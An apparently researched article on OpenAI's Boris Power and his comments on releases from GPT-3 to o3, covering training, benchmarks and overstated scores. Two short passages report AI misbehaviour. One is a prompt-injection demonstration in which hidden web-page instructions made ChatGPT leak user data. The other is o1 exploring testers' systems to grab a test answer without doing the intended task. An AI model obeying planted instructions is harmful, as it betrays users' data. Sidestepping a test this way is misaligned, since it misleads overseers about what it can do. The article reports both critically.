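# Boris Power on OpenAI's model releases, from GPT-4 to the reasoning models

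## Boris Power's job and the record of his remarks

Boris Power is Head of Applied Research at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. He joined around early 2021 and has spent much of his time there working with outside companies that want to build on OpenAI's language models. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write, answer questions and produce computer code. Power often comments publicly on OpenAI's new models, mostly in short posts on the social network X and sometimes in talks or interviews.

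Power came to AI through board games, as he told Aparna Dhinakaran in a conference conversation in about April 2023, recorded in *OpenAI's Boris Power On Empowering the Engineer and the Implications of ChatGPT* from Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI models. He played chess when he was young, studied AI at university and began a doctorate on the game of Go, but gave it up because he preferred practical applications. The Org's *Boris Power*, a staff-directory profile, lists the university as Edinburgh and the subject of the doctorate as deep reinforcement learning. He then worked as a software engineer at the travel company Skyscanner and as lead data scientist at Mudano, which the consultancy Accenture later bought. He was also an early outside user of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and wanted to know what it could do for financial firms.

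In 2023 Power's team at OpenAI was called Partnerships Research. He told Dhinakaran that it was the team most closely engaged with real uses of the models, and that its task was to find the line between what they could do and what they were "not quite good enough" for. The team advised developers directly, sometimes trained a model further for a particular use, and told OpenAI's researchers what it had learned about what worked and what didn't. OpenAI made some of this work public through Evals, a library to which outsiders could add tasks that GPT-4 did not reliably solve, and the Cookbook, a collection of worked examples for developers.

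By August 2025 The Org listed Power as Head of Applied Research, while OpenAI described him that month as leading research partnerships. His title had changed, but his work seems to have stayed much the same. An OpenAI job advert carried by the job board Teal in early 2026 placed the Applied Research team inside OpenAI for Science, a group that applies the newest models to scientific and commercially important fields, partly through partnerships with established companies. The advert does not describe Power's own duties.

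He also co-wrote *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues, January 2022), a 25-author paper on turning a passage of text or code into a list of numbers so that a computer can search by meaning. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits him under capability evaluations, novel capability discovery and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and lists him as one of four people under "real-world use case evaluations". The lists are alphabetical and don't show how much each person did, but they place him among the people who tried GPT-4 before the public could.

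### A witness with an interest

People who do this kind of work learn things that published test scores leave out. A model may do very well on exam questions and still be useless to a bank because the bank's contracts are too long for it, its replies are in the wrong format, or one error in fifty is too many. Someone who works alongside the bank's engineers learns this early, and learns it again at the next company. When Power describes what customers can do with a model, he is often describing something that he or his team has watched.

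He also has reasons to want a release to go well. He works for OpenAI, which sells the models, and his team can find partners more easily when people think highly of the newest one. The Org also lists him as a part-time technical adviser to the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. The companies he sees are an unrepresentative sample of customers, since a firm that gets early access and help from OpenAI's researchers has a better chance of success than one that signs up alone.

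OpenAI's project with Retro Biosciences, a start-up that works on ageing, is an example of how the two things mix. OpenAI further trained a scaled-down version of GPT-4o, mostly on protein sequences. Retro's scientists then asked this model for new versions of two proteins that help turn adult cells back into stem cells. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) reports that more than 30% of the suggested variants of one protein beat the natural version in Retro's laboratory screen, compared with a typical rate of less than 10%. The redesigned proteins raised the markers of stem-cell reprogramming more than fifty-fold.

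Power, whom OpenAI credited under "leadership", commented that with expert researchers involved, "problems that once took years can shift in days". That claim is much broader than the laboratory results, which are specific and which other biologists can try to repeat. OpenAI compared the result with 15 years of earlier work on related proteins but did not say how long its own project took, so readers cannot check the "days" from the announcement. OpenAI disclosed that its chief executive, Sam Altman, is an investor in Retro.

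This is a reason to trust some of Power's remarks more than others, though it doesn't make him unreliable. A detail that outsiders can check deserves more trust than a general statement about progress. So does a remark that doesn't serve OpenAI's interests, such as his view in the 2023 conversation that autonomous AI agents were over-hyped.

### How OpenAI trains and tests its models

In his posts, Power assumes that readers know how a model is made. The longest and most expensive stage is pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by a large group of experts, developers show a model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text. Each time it gets this wrong, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights,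 the numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another. The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge and continues any text fluently, but may continue a question with more questions.

Fine-tuning means training that finished model further on a smaller set of examples, to suit it to a task. A hospital might use a few thousand X-ray reports.

Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't require anyone to supply the ideal answer. The model makes several attempts, each attempt is scored, and the training program adjusts the model towards those that scored higher. The difficulty is in producing the scores. A computer can often check a result in mathematics or programming, but it can't check a letter of condolence in the same way, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for that sort of task.

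OpenAI (2022) explained the procedure when it launched ChatGPT. Human trainers first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the company fine-tuned a model on these. Trainers then ranked several alternative replies to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model, called a reward model, to predict which replies people would prefer. Finally, the chatbot wrote new replies, the reward model scored them, and training pushed the chatbot towards replies that scored highly. OpenAI repeated this process several times.

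The method's score measures what people like, and people can like a wrong answer. This weakness matters for almost everything people later argued about. OpenAI admitted in the launch post that this stage of training had no "source of truth" and that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense. It also admitted that the model was wordy, partly because the trainers had preferred longer answers.

Later models used RL more heavily. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned through RL to work through a problem in writing, called its chain of thought, before it answers. This takes more computing each time someone asks a question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes earlier improvements mostly to larger models and more data, and those since January 2025 increasingly to training after pre-training and to extra computing at the time of use. So a "new model" in 2023 and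 a "new model" in 2025 could be new in quite different ways, and a remark about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 reached human-level performance on certain difficult professional and academic benchmarks, and its partners ran a simulated bar exam as part of the testing. A benchmark gives every model the same questions, but it can mislead if those questions were in the training data, because the model may be remembering answers rather than working them out. OpenAI had a separate group investigate such contamination for GPT-4. A good score may also fail to carry over to useful work. In 2025, OpenAI said that computer-run tests of protein models were often of limited value, so it took its own model to Retro's laboratory. Power's observations from customers are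 most useful for judging whether a model's scores carry over to useful work, though they lack a benchmark's fixed questions and scoring rule.

### GPT-3 and ChatGPT

People at OpenAI repeatedly mention two launches from before GPT-4 when they talk about releases, and Power later compared the o1 model with GPT-3.

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outsiders on 11 June 2020 through an API, the paid interface through which developers build its models into their own products. The model was very large for its time. According to *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, an article from that summer, it had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor. Developers sent in text and got back a continuation. To set the model a task, they typed a few examples, and the model continued the pattern.

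OpenAI was frank that it did not yet know what the model was good for. OpenAI (2020) invited applicants to help it "explore the strengths and limits of this technology", and gave the difficulty of predicting uses as one reason for a private trial in which it could cut off abusers. It reviewed each application before the developer could offer it to the public. It also said that it needed the revenue. Power was one of the outsiders who explored the model, which may be part of why he thought of GPT-3 years later as an example of a model released before people had found uses for it.

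ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 as a free web page that people could use without applying for access or writing code. OpenAI had fine-tuned its model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year, so the model was not especially new. The public noticed the conversation format, the RLHF and the open access. Altman reported a million users within five days, and UBS analysts estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Power told Dhinakaran that people had started saying he worked "at chatGPT", because they knew the product but had not heard of the company.

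OpenAI was still asking users to find out what it had made, and it ran a contest for feedback on ChatGPT's faults with a prize of up to $500 in API credit. Far more people could now answer, because anyone with a browser could test a claim about ChatGPT the same evening. When people could use a model only through a developer's product, testing a claim about what it could do could take months, because somebody had to build the product first.

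Six later releases form the background to Power's remarks:

- GPT-4, 14 March 2023, the day on which Guzman reported it in *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4* (2023). It accepted images as well as text. The programmer Simon Willison, in *GPT-4 Developer Livestream*, was most struck by a launch demonstration in which the model answered tax questions from a pasted copy of the tax code.
- GPT-4o, 13 May 2024, a single model for text, images and sound.
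- o1, 12 September 2024 in a preview version and 5 December 2024 in full. It was OpenAI's first reasoning model.
- o3, 16 April 2025, which OpenAI presented as its most powerful reasoning model, with training in when and how to use tools.
- GPT-5, 7 August 2025. Willison published notes on its characteristics and pricing the same day.
- GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026. It went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and API developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had held it back for extra safety testing.

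### What survives of his remarks

Power has made most of his remarks about these models on X, as is normal in his profession. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) describes how the field's releases, papers, job moves and technical disputes all play out there in real time. Its latest example is a fierce round of news coverage set off by two Anthropic employees' posts about the dangers of AI. Posting on X suits quick reactions, but a post written within hours of a launch rarely includes a method, a sample or a definition of terms, and its author may not have expected anyone to read it a year later.

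Many of Power's posts survive only because somebody else quoted them. This skews the record toward posts that were striking or turned out to be wrong, since people seldom quote dull, accurate ones. His best-known post, about GPT-5 and a set of unsolved mathematical problems, became known because its claim was false. People who quote him also tend to leave out the message he was answering, and without it a two-line post may lose much of its meaning.

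The longer talks are better evidence of what Power thinks, because he had room to qualify his claims and could be asked follow-up questions, but there are few of them. Even the 2023 conversation needs care, because the transcript Arize published is rough. In one place it gives GPT-4 as "Jupyter four". It also credits Dhinakaran with a sentence about the bank Morgan Stanley that plainly continues Power's answer, and credits Power with one of her questions, about customers who worry over made-up facts.

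Only Digg has tried to survey Power's posts in bulk. Once a general news site, Digg now aggregates AI news by following 1,000 people in AI research, investing and media, whom it chose from the pattern of connections on X, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*. In June 2026, its page on Power covered 180 posts that software had sorted by topic and tone. Such sorting gives at best a rough idea of what a person posts about. Software easily mistakes a joke for enthusiasm, and counting cheerful and critical posts doesn't show which of them were right.

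With a record like this, the lack of a remark about some model does not show that Power said nothing about it.

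## GPT-4 and GPT-4o: what Power said developers could build

Power spoke to Dhinakaran in April 2023, when GPT-4 was about a month old. She asked how much serious use he had seen, beyond people typing questions into a chat window. Power said his view differed from most people's because he had spent two years with early partners who were putting OpenAI's models into real products. In Arize's transcript, he mentions the bank Morgan Stanley, which was organising its internal knowledge; the payments company Stripe, which was fighting fraud; and Harvey, which was applying GPT-4 to law.

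In two of his other examples, the customer had helped improve the model. The government of Iceland, which wanted to preserve its language, had published a huge collection of Icelandic text and a set of language tasks that any model could learn from. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, had spent 20 hours writing examples of good tutoring, and Power thought this work had improved GPT-4's teaching. So some of what Power admired in GPT-4 came from outside experts who, unlike ordinary developers, had OpenAI's attention.

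### Be My Eyes

Power's favourite example was Be My Eyes, an app for people who are blind or have low vision. It had always connected them with sighted volunteers, and had 6.3 million volunteers by March 2023. A user who wanted to know what was in a tin might wait five minutes for a volunteer. With GPT-4, Power said, the user could take a photo, ask a question about it and get an answer within ten seconds.

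In *Introducing Be My AI (formerly Virtual Volunteer) for People who are Blind* (2023), Be My Eyes gives the example of a photo of the inside of a fridge. The model names the food, works out what the user could cook with it and offers step-by-step recipes.

This needs a model that can take a picture and a question together and then keep talking about the picture. Software could already name objects in photos. In OpenAI's *Be My Eyes*, the app's technology chief, Jesper Hvirring Henriksen, explained that such software could identify a ball on the floor but couldn't discuss whether someone might trip over it. GPT-4 could apply what it had learned from text to what was in the photo.

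Power also noticed a change in what people asked. Users had not liked to bother a volunteer with trivial questions, but now some were using the app to read fashion magazines. OpenAI later reported that the trial had grown from nearly 200 testers to 16,000 users by September 2023, and that they requested 25,000 descriptions a day, or about one and a half each. These figures fit Power's account, though they don't show what people asked about.

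However, Power said OpenAI had released GPT-4's vision only to this customer, so the developers in his audience could not yet build anything like his favourite product.

### Errors, and who catches them

Dhinakaran told Power that customers of her company, Arize, worried most about accuracy and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Power answered that on "some of the examples", hallucinations had fallen from 40% with GPT-3.5 to 2% with GPT-4.

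OpenAI published a much smaller improvement. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, GPT-4 was 19 percentage points more accurate than the latest GPT-3.5 model on nine sets of factual questions, which OpenAI designed to catch models out. Both figures could be right, since customers' questions are probably easier than trick questions. But Power did not say which examples he meant or how anyone counted the errors, so the 19-point figure is the better guide.

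He was not sure that hallucinations needed a special remedy, because each new version produced fewer of them through greater scale and the existing methods. OpenAI's results suggest that the methods mattered a great deal. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 after pre-training, and most of the improvement came with RLHF. However, GPT-4's confidence in an answer generally matched its chance of being right before RLHF, and the match was much worse afterwards, which made it harder for developers to pick out doubtful answers automatically.

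Power advised keeping a human expert to check the output, probably for a long time. He called language models jacks of all trades that were not very good at any one specialty by a human expert's standards. He expected them to be most useful in fields such as law, medicine and accounting, where there is a lot of unstructured text and clients already pay experts well. In a lawsuit, for example, the AI would collect the relevant earlier cases and a lawyer would review them. He said everyone would get "a little promotion" and manage ten AI employees.

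This only saves time if checking is quicker than doing the work. A lawyer can quickly confirm that a case on the list exists and is relevant, but finding out whether the model missed an important one may mean doing the search again. Checking was harder for Be My Eyes users because they couldn't see the photo. The app offered to connect them with a volunteer when the model couldn't answer, but that doesn't help when the model gives a confident wrong answer. Such a mistake could matter much more with a medicine label than with a fashion magazine.

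### Choosing a model and giving it the facts

Power also gave a talk in 2023 on building products around these models. A short notice, AIPressRoom's *Building AI-first products using OpenAI with Boris Power*, records that he compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on context length and latency, and also compared fine-tuning, embeddings and prompting. The notice lists only the topics, but he explained most of his reasoning to Dhinakaran.

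Context length is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Power said that GPT-3 could handle about 2,000 tokens, or three to four pages, and that GPT-4 could handle 8,000. OpenAI was also testing a 32,000-token version, which he put at about 50 pages. The longer context gave developers a good reason to choose GPT-4 for products that had to process long contracts.

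GPT-3.5 had lower latency than GPT-4, meaning users waited less time for a reply. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) gives average delays for ChatGPT's voice feature of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. A five-second delay matters little to someone reviewing a contract, but it is long in a conversation. In OpenAI's blind comparison of replies to 5,214 real prompts, human judges preferred GPT-4's on 70.2%. For much of the remainder, a developer using GPT-4 would have paid more and waited longer without getting a better reply.

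Even 50 pages is too little for most companies' documents. Suppose an insurer wants an assistant that can answer staff questions from a 5,000-page manual. Power's solution was embeddings, lists of numbers that let a computer search text by meaning. The developer splits the manual into passages and computes an embedding for each one. When somebody asks a question, the software computes its embedding, finds the closest passages and pastes them into the prompt, and the model uses them to answer. Power said you could almost think of the context as infinite if you trusted the search. But if the search misses a relevant passage, the model has to answer without it.

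Power warned that fine-tuning a model on the manual was a poor way to teach it the contents, although many people would expect it to work. Fine-tuning teaches a model the style of a set of documents much better than the facts in them, so the insurer could end up with a model that invents rules and writes them in the company's style.

He recommended fine-tuning for a narrower case, where a company has been trying to improve a measure for years and even half a percentage point is worth a lot of money. The company should know exactly what goes into the model and what should come out, and have plenty of excellent past examples. A small fine-tuned model could then be cheaper, faster and better than a big one. For anything new he recommended prompting, or writing careful instructions, because his team had seen it succeed sooner. A developer can rewrite an instruction and try again at once, but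 with fine-tuning, changing their mind means redoing the training examples.

This is probably the most useful part of the interview. Power had watched many customers try things, and he steers some of them away from OpenAI's most expensive model. The numbers were soon out of date, as he had expected when he named longer contexts as one way forward. In November 2023 OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, which could take in 128,000 tokens, about the length of a book, and cost less to use, according to *Generative AI as Development Platform*.

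### The launch results

OpenAI's published tests covered far more ground than Power's examples. Five of them give an idea of the range:

| Test | Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | US lawyers' licensing exam, with multiple-choice and written answers | 213 of 400 | 298 of 400 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions | 48.1% | 67.0% |
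| Leetcode, hard level | Programming puzzles | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
| AP English Literature | US school exam, marked from 1 to 5 | 2 | 2 |

The bar exam got the most attention, because OpenAI put GPT-4's score at about the 90th percentile of human candidates and GPT-3.5's at about the 10th. The GPT-4 percentile was probably too high. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) sets out objections that a researcher named Martinez raised in 2023. GPT-4 was compared with people who sat the Illinois exam in February, many of whom were retaking it after failing in July, so the group was weak. The people who marked its written answers did not use the real exam's standardised marking scheme, and they presented only its best performances. GPT-4 still reached a passing standard.

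MMLU is a simpler test. The model sees five solved questions and then chooses among four answers to a new one, so guessing would score about 25%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, compared with 75.2% for the best earlier system, counting those tuned for the test. OpenAI also translated the questions into 26 other languages, and in 24 of them GPT-4 did better than any earlier model had done in English. That makes Power's remark about Icelandic more believable, although OpenAI's test measured knowledge rather than the ability to write good Icelandic prose.

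The bottom two rows of the table support his "jack of all trades" description. GPT-4 could pass the bar exam, but it failed nearly all the hard programming puzzles and did no better than its predecessor on English literature.

The exam results are weak evidence of GPT-4's vision, the ability that impressed him most. When OpenAI gave GPT-4 the pictures in the questions, its score on the mathematical part of the GRE, a test for entry to graduate school, rose from 157 to 163 out of 170. On the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest, its score fell from 36 to 30 out of 150. Exam diagrams are very different from photos of fridges, so the trial with blind users was much better evidence.

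All these results are now out of date. By mid-2026, even GPT-4o, which came after GPT-4, ranked only 169th of 248 models, according to *GPT-4o (May 2024)*, a page from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress.

OpenAI disclosed limitations that the tests did not measure. GPT-4 knew little about events after September 2021 and did not learn from experience. It sometimes accepted obviously false statements from users, and it did not check its work when it was likely to be wrong. Developers could partly fix the outdated knowledge by supplying newer text, which was the appeal of plugins.

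### Plugins, agents and what Power expected next

Plugins connected ChatGPT to outside services. OpenAI explained that ChatGPT added a list of the user's plugins to the prompt, with instructions for using each one, so that the model could call them when needed. The first plugins came from companies such as Expedia, Instacart and Wolfram, and OpenAI supplied a web browser and a tool for running code.

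Power was more excited about plugins than about agents, which are programs that let a model plan and carry out a long task by itself. He saw plugins, which "just give extra information to the model", as a first step. He said people would need far more monitoring before they could trust models to act in the world.

By June 2023, Willison was using the browser and the code tool every day but hadn't found a plugin from another company that he kept using. He also reported a demonstration by Johann Rehberger, who hid instructions in a web page. When ChatGPT read the page through a plugin, the instructions made it leak the user's private data. In this case, extra information was enough to make the model do something harmful, which strengthens Power's argument for monitoring and weakens his reason for being relaxed about plugins.

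Power had tried the popular agents, including Auto-GPT, the best known. He found that in most of their demonstrations, either GPT-4 could do the same thing from a single good prompt, or the agent became brittle and made a few mistakes at every stage. Such mistakes add up, so a system that gets each step right nine times in ten will finish ten steps without an error only about a third of the time. He still thought that agents were a good idea and that the models "might be there in a year or two".

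He expected ordinary workers to lead the spread of AI. Friends of his from school, in very different industries, were already copying text in and out of ChatGPT for small tasks, and he hoped their employers would notice and build the model into their systems properly. He thought this would be hard for them, because they might have to rethink which departments and products they needed.

Power mentioned Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, only briefly. He included its API in a list of recent launches and later cited Whisper as a model OpenAI had released openly. He did not think the company should release GPT-4 openly, because API access let OpenAI watch for serious misuse. That is a real safety argument, but OpenAI also makes its money by selling that access.

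### GPT-4o

GPT-4o followed in May 2024. In ChatGPT's earlier voice feature, one model turned speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third model read it aloud, so the speaker's tone never reached the model that wrote the reply. GPT-4o handled text, images and sound in a single network, and OpenAI gave its average response time to speech as 320 milliseconds. It only matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, but it cost developers half as much and ran twice as fast. Developers could also send it images, which only Be My Eyes could do in April 2023. The new voice feature was not ready for the public, and Fortune (2024) reported that the sound kept cutting out during the launch demonstration. Lazzaro (2025) reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft add new image generation and AI agent features* that OpenAI added image generation with GPT-4o to ChatGPT in March 2025.

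## o1 and o3: a new kind of training and a limited product

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and Power posted about it twice on X. The first post was about the training. "First time proper RL over the space of language!" he wrote, recalling how computers had got better at Go by playing against themselves. He was much more cautious in the second post, which was about the product.

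### How OpenAI trained o1

The idea behind o1 is older than the model. In 2021 Giambattista Parascandolo, a researcher who had recently joined OpenAI, gave GPT-3 a word problem about a shop that sold 29 bags of potatoes in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, with each bag weighing 7 kilograms. GPT-3 answered 46 kilograms, but 46 was the number of bags. When he told it to think about the problem first, it worked out 203 kilograms for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, and reached the right total of 322.

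Parascandolo told this story with two colleagues at OpenAI's online event *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). He explained that the trick was unreliable and that the model could not sustain it for long. People rarely write down their inner monologue, so a model had few examples to imitate. OpenAI's solution was to use reinforcement learning to let the model develop its own way of working.

OpenAI began with ordinary pre-training on web data, scientific literature, material from partners and its own datasets, according to its safety report on the full model (OpenAI, 2024). It then used reinforcement learning to push the model's chain of thought towards the kinds of reasoning that worked. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model learned to notice its mistakes, split a hard step into easier ones and try another approach when one was failing.

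In one of OpenAI's examples, the model had to decode a message about the number of Rs in "strawberry" after seeing one solved case. It counted letters, tried anagrams and simple substitutions, and gave up on each. Eventually it found that averaging the alphabet positions of each pair of letters in the code gave the position of one letter in the message.

OpenAI also published two graphs of o1's accuracy on a mathematics exam. Accuracy rose steadily with the amount of RL and with the amount of computing the model used on each answer. Both graphs have a logarithmic scale for computing, so each further gain required several times as much computing as the one before.

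OpenAI did not explain where the practice problems came from, how it scored the attempts, or whether it gave credit for individual steps. *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, an analysis published in the Interconnects newsletter soon after the launch, offers a detailed guess that OpenAI scored each step of the working as well as the final answer. The simplest alternative is that OpenAI scored only the final answers.

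### The comparison with Go

Power had once begun a doctorate on Go. Self-play is easiest to follow in AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program from Google's AI company DeepMind. It started with only the rules. Given a position, a neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win. The program used these suggestions to search several moves ahead, which led it to better moves than the network would have picked alone. It played a whole game against itself this way, and the rules determined the winner. Training then adjusted the network to suggest the moves that the search had chosen and to predict the actual winner. The program used the improved network in the next games, and over millions of games it went from random moves to superhuman play.

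The analogy holds for the basic mechanism. Both programs try things, and training reinforces what succeeds, so both can find methods that nobody showed them. But o1 started from a vast amount of human writing, which makes it closer in that respect to the original AlphaGo, which learned from records of human games before it played against itself.

The analogy is weaker when it comes to the opponent, because o1 had none. A Go program that plays itself always faces a player of its own strength, so the task gets harder as the program improves. o1's training instead needed a supply of problems hard enough to teach it something, but not so hard that every attempt failed.

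A computer can also use the rules of Go to determine who won any game, but it can check the answers to only some questions in language. When OpenAI's trainers compared unlabelled replies, they preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin in data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not on some writing tasks. Ahmed El-Kishky, another of the researchers at the event, said that reasoning didn't help with personal writing or editing, and might hurt a little. One would expect this if most of the training had used checkable answers. Parascandolo still thought that longer thinking should eventually improve everything, including haikus.

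Unlike a Go program, a model working outside a game can also get the reward without doing the task. In one of OpenAI's hacking tests, the model had to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer, but the software failed to start. El-Kishky said the model looked around the testers' own system, started a new copy of the software and took the answer. He presented this as a useful ability, but it also let the model answer correctly without the break-in that the test was meant to measure.

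Power's "first time" is wrong if taken literally. RLHF, which trains a model on human preferences, is also reinforcement learning on language, and OpenAI had used it for ChatGPT two years earlier. The claim therefore depends on what Power meant by "proper", which he did not define.

The word could describe a real difference. RLHF gives a single score to a whole reply, so the model gets little information about where it went wrong. As Interconnects explained, RL also levels off, or even makes a model worse, unless the model explores a wide range of approaches. o1 kept improving across the range OpenAI published. But the same analysis says o1's training grew out of RLHF, so Power's post overstates the break with earlier work.

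### "Not a mass product"

In his second post, Power said o1's release was much closer to GPT-3's than to ChatGPT's. He called o1 a new paradigm that some people would find incredibly valuable for things "even we at OpenAI can't predict". But he said it was "not a mass product that just works" and would not bring everyone new value without effort. He also said he was confident of "another ChatGPT moment soon".

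Some of his colleagues used stronger words. El-Kishky called o1 a "revolutionary new paradigm", and Parascandolo said reasoning was probably the last big open question in AI. Altman's view was closer to Power's, and he described the model as "still flawed, still limited".

OpenAI's advice supports Power. Its guide for developers, *Reasoning models*, said the o1 models were "not intended to replace GPT-4o in all use-cases". GPT-4o remained the right choice for products that needed images, connections to other software or consistently fast replies. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2024) said GPT-4o would be more capable "for many common cases" in the near term. o1-preview could not browse the web or open a file. OpenAI limited ChatGPT subscribers to 30 o1-preview messages a week and raised the limit to 50 five days later.

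Developers could use o1-preview through the API only if they had already spent at least $1,000 with OpenAI. VentureBeat reported that the model cost $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. It also reported that waits sometimes lasted several minutes.

The real difference in cost was larger, because o1-preview produced much more text. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, noted that OpenAI charged for the chain of thought as output but did not show it to developers. OpenAI suggested allowing about 25,000 tokens for this hidden working, which would cost $1.50 before the model began its answer. As reasons for hiding it, OpenAI cited competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the unedited working for signs of manipulation. Willison called the policy a big step backwards for developers, who could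 no longer see how the model had handled their prompts.

Developers also had to change some of their prompting habits for o1. In 2023, Power had recommended pasting passages from documents into the prompt. OpenAI told developers who did this to give o1 only the most relevant passages, because extra text could make the model overcomplicate its answer. Hongyu Ren, the third researcher at the event, advised against telling o1 to think step by step, since it did so anyway.

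The comparison with GPT-3 works best for the search for uses. Willison asked people for prompts that failed on GPT-4o but worked on o1-preview, and found that good examples were "still a bit thin on the ground". Jason Wei, an OpenAI researcher who helped create the model, said it was hard to find questions that GPT-4o got wrong and o1 got right, and whose answers Wei could grade. Customers would also have trouble grading answers, because fewer people can tell whether a model's answer to a hard question is correct as the model improves.

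In other ways the two releases were different. Paying ChatGPT users could try o1-preview on the first day, whereas GPT-3 went only to approved developers. OpenAI also had some uses in mind, such as annotating cell-sequencing data and deriving formulas for quantum optics. When it opened the full o1 to developers that December, OpenAI reported that developers had used the preview for customer support, supply-chain decisions and financial forecasts, which are useful jobs that people could have predicted.

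### What o1 scored at launch

The most quoted result came from the launch announcement. On "a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad", GPT-4o solved 13% of the problems and "the reasoning model" solved 83%. The exam was the AIME, a 15-question test for strong American high-school students. It is a qualifier for the US national olympiad, not directly for the international one.

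The 83% did not belong to the model that people could use that day. OpenAI tested three models, and the full o1 was still in development:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Full o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, hard science questions, one attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces, programming contests | 11th percentile | 62nd percentile | 89th percentile |
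| MMLU, general knowledge, one attempt | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

For the headline figures, OpenAI ran every question 64 times and took the most common answer. The comparison is fair because it did this for both models, but few users would ask a question 64 times. With a single attempt, o1-preview, the version subscribers could use, scored about 45%, still nearly five times GPT-4o's score. OpenAI's claim that o1 would rank among the top 500 students in the country relied on 1,000 attempts at each question and a trained scoring function to choose among them.

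Memorized answers probably don't explain the improvement in mathematics. Students took these exams in early 2024, after o1-preview's knowledge cutoff, which VentureBeat reported as October 2023.

GPQA Diamond tests physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI recruited people with doctorates to answer the same questions, and o1 beat them, though the company cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects". On single attempts, the full o1 scored 92.8% in physics, up from GPT-4o's 59.5%, but only 69.2% in biology, up from 61.6%.

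OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further on programming and tested it on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the same time limit as the human contestants. With the permitted 50 submissions per problem, it ranked in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions, it scored above the gold-medal threshold. Many attempts can make up for a good deal of skill if a machine can check the answers quickly, but a lawyer who has to read each answer cannot use the model this way.

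### o3 as announced and as released

OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December 2024 and announced its successor, o3, 15 days later. *o3, Oh My*, by the blogger thezvi, collects the reactions. Nat McAleese of OpenAI described o1 as "just" a language model trained with RL, and o3 as the result of scaling up the RL further. o3 scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, and its Codeforces rating of about 2,700 put it among the best human competitors. Wei contrasted the three months between the o1 and o3 announcements with the one or two years between models that relied on larger pre-training. The blogger thought the real gap was closer to four or five months, because OpenAI had announced o3 before testing it for safety.

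This strongly supported Power's enthusiasm about the training. The coverage of o3 quotes several of his colleagues but not Power, so the comparison has to rely on his posts about o1.

Two of the announced results looked less impressive after the release on 16 April 2025. The first was on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of one grid turned into another, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported 75.7% within the competition's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Even the cheaper setting cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each, according to Willison (2024) in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*.

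The Decoder reported that the o3 customers received scored 41% at its low computing setting and 53% at medium. On a harder second version of the test, it scored below 3%. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that this was a different model from the one in December.

Critics had also objected that the December model had trained on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. That seems a weaker complaint, because the puzzles exist for training, there were only a few hundred of them, and the test used different ones.

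The second result was on FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems, many of which would take specialists hours or days. A model can run Python code while it works and gets a point only for a correct final answer (Our World in Data, 2026). In December OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems. At the time, no other model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI, which created the test, measured about 10% for the released model in April.

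OpenAI had disclosed the conditions behind the score. According to a TechCrunch report carried by BusinessGhana, OpenAI's research chief Mark Chen said in December that the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", and the company had also published a lower figure. But the headline score was the one that spread, and customers could not buy the system that produced it.

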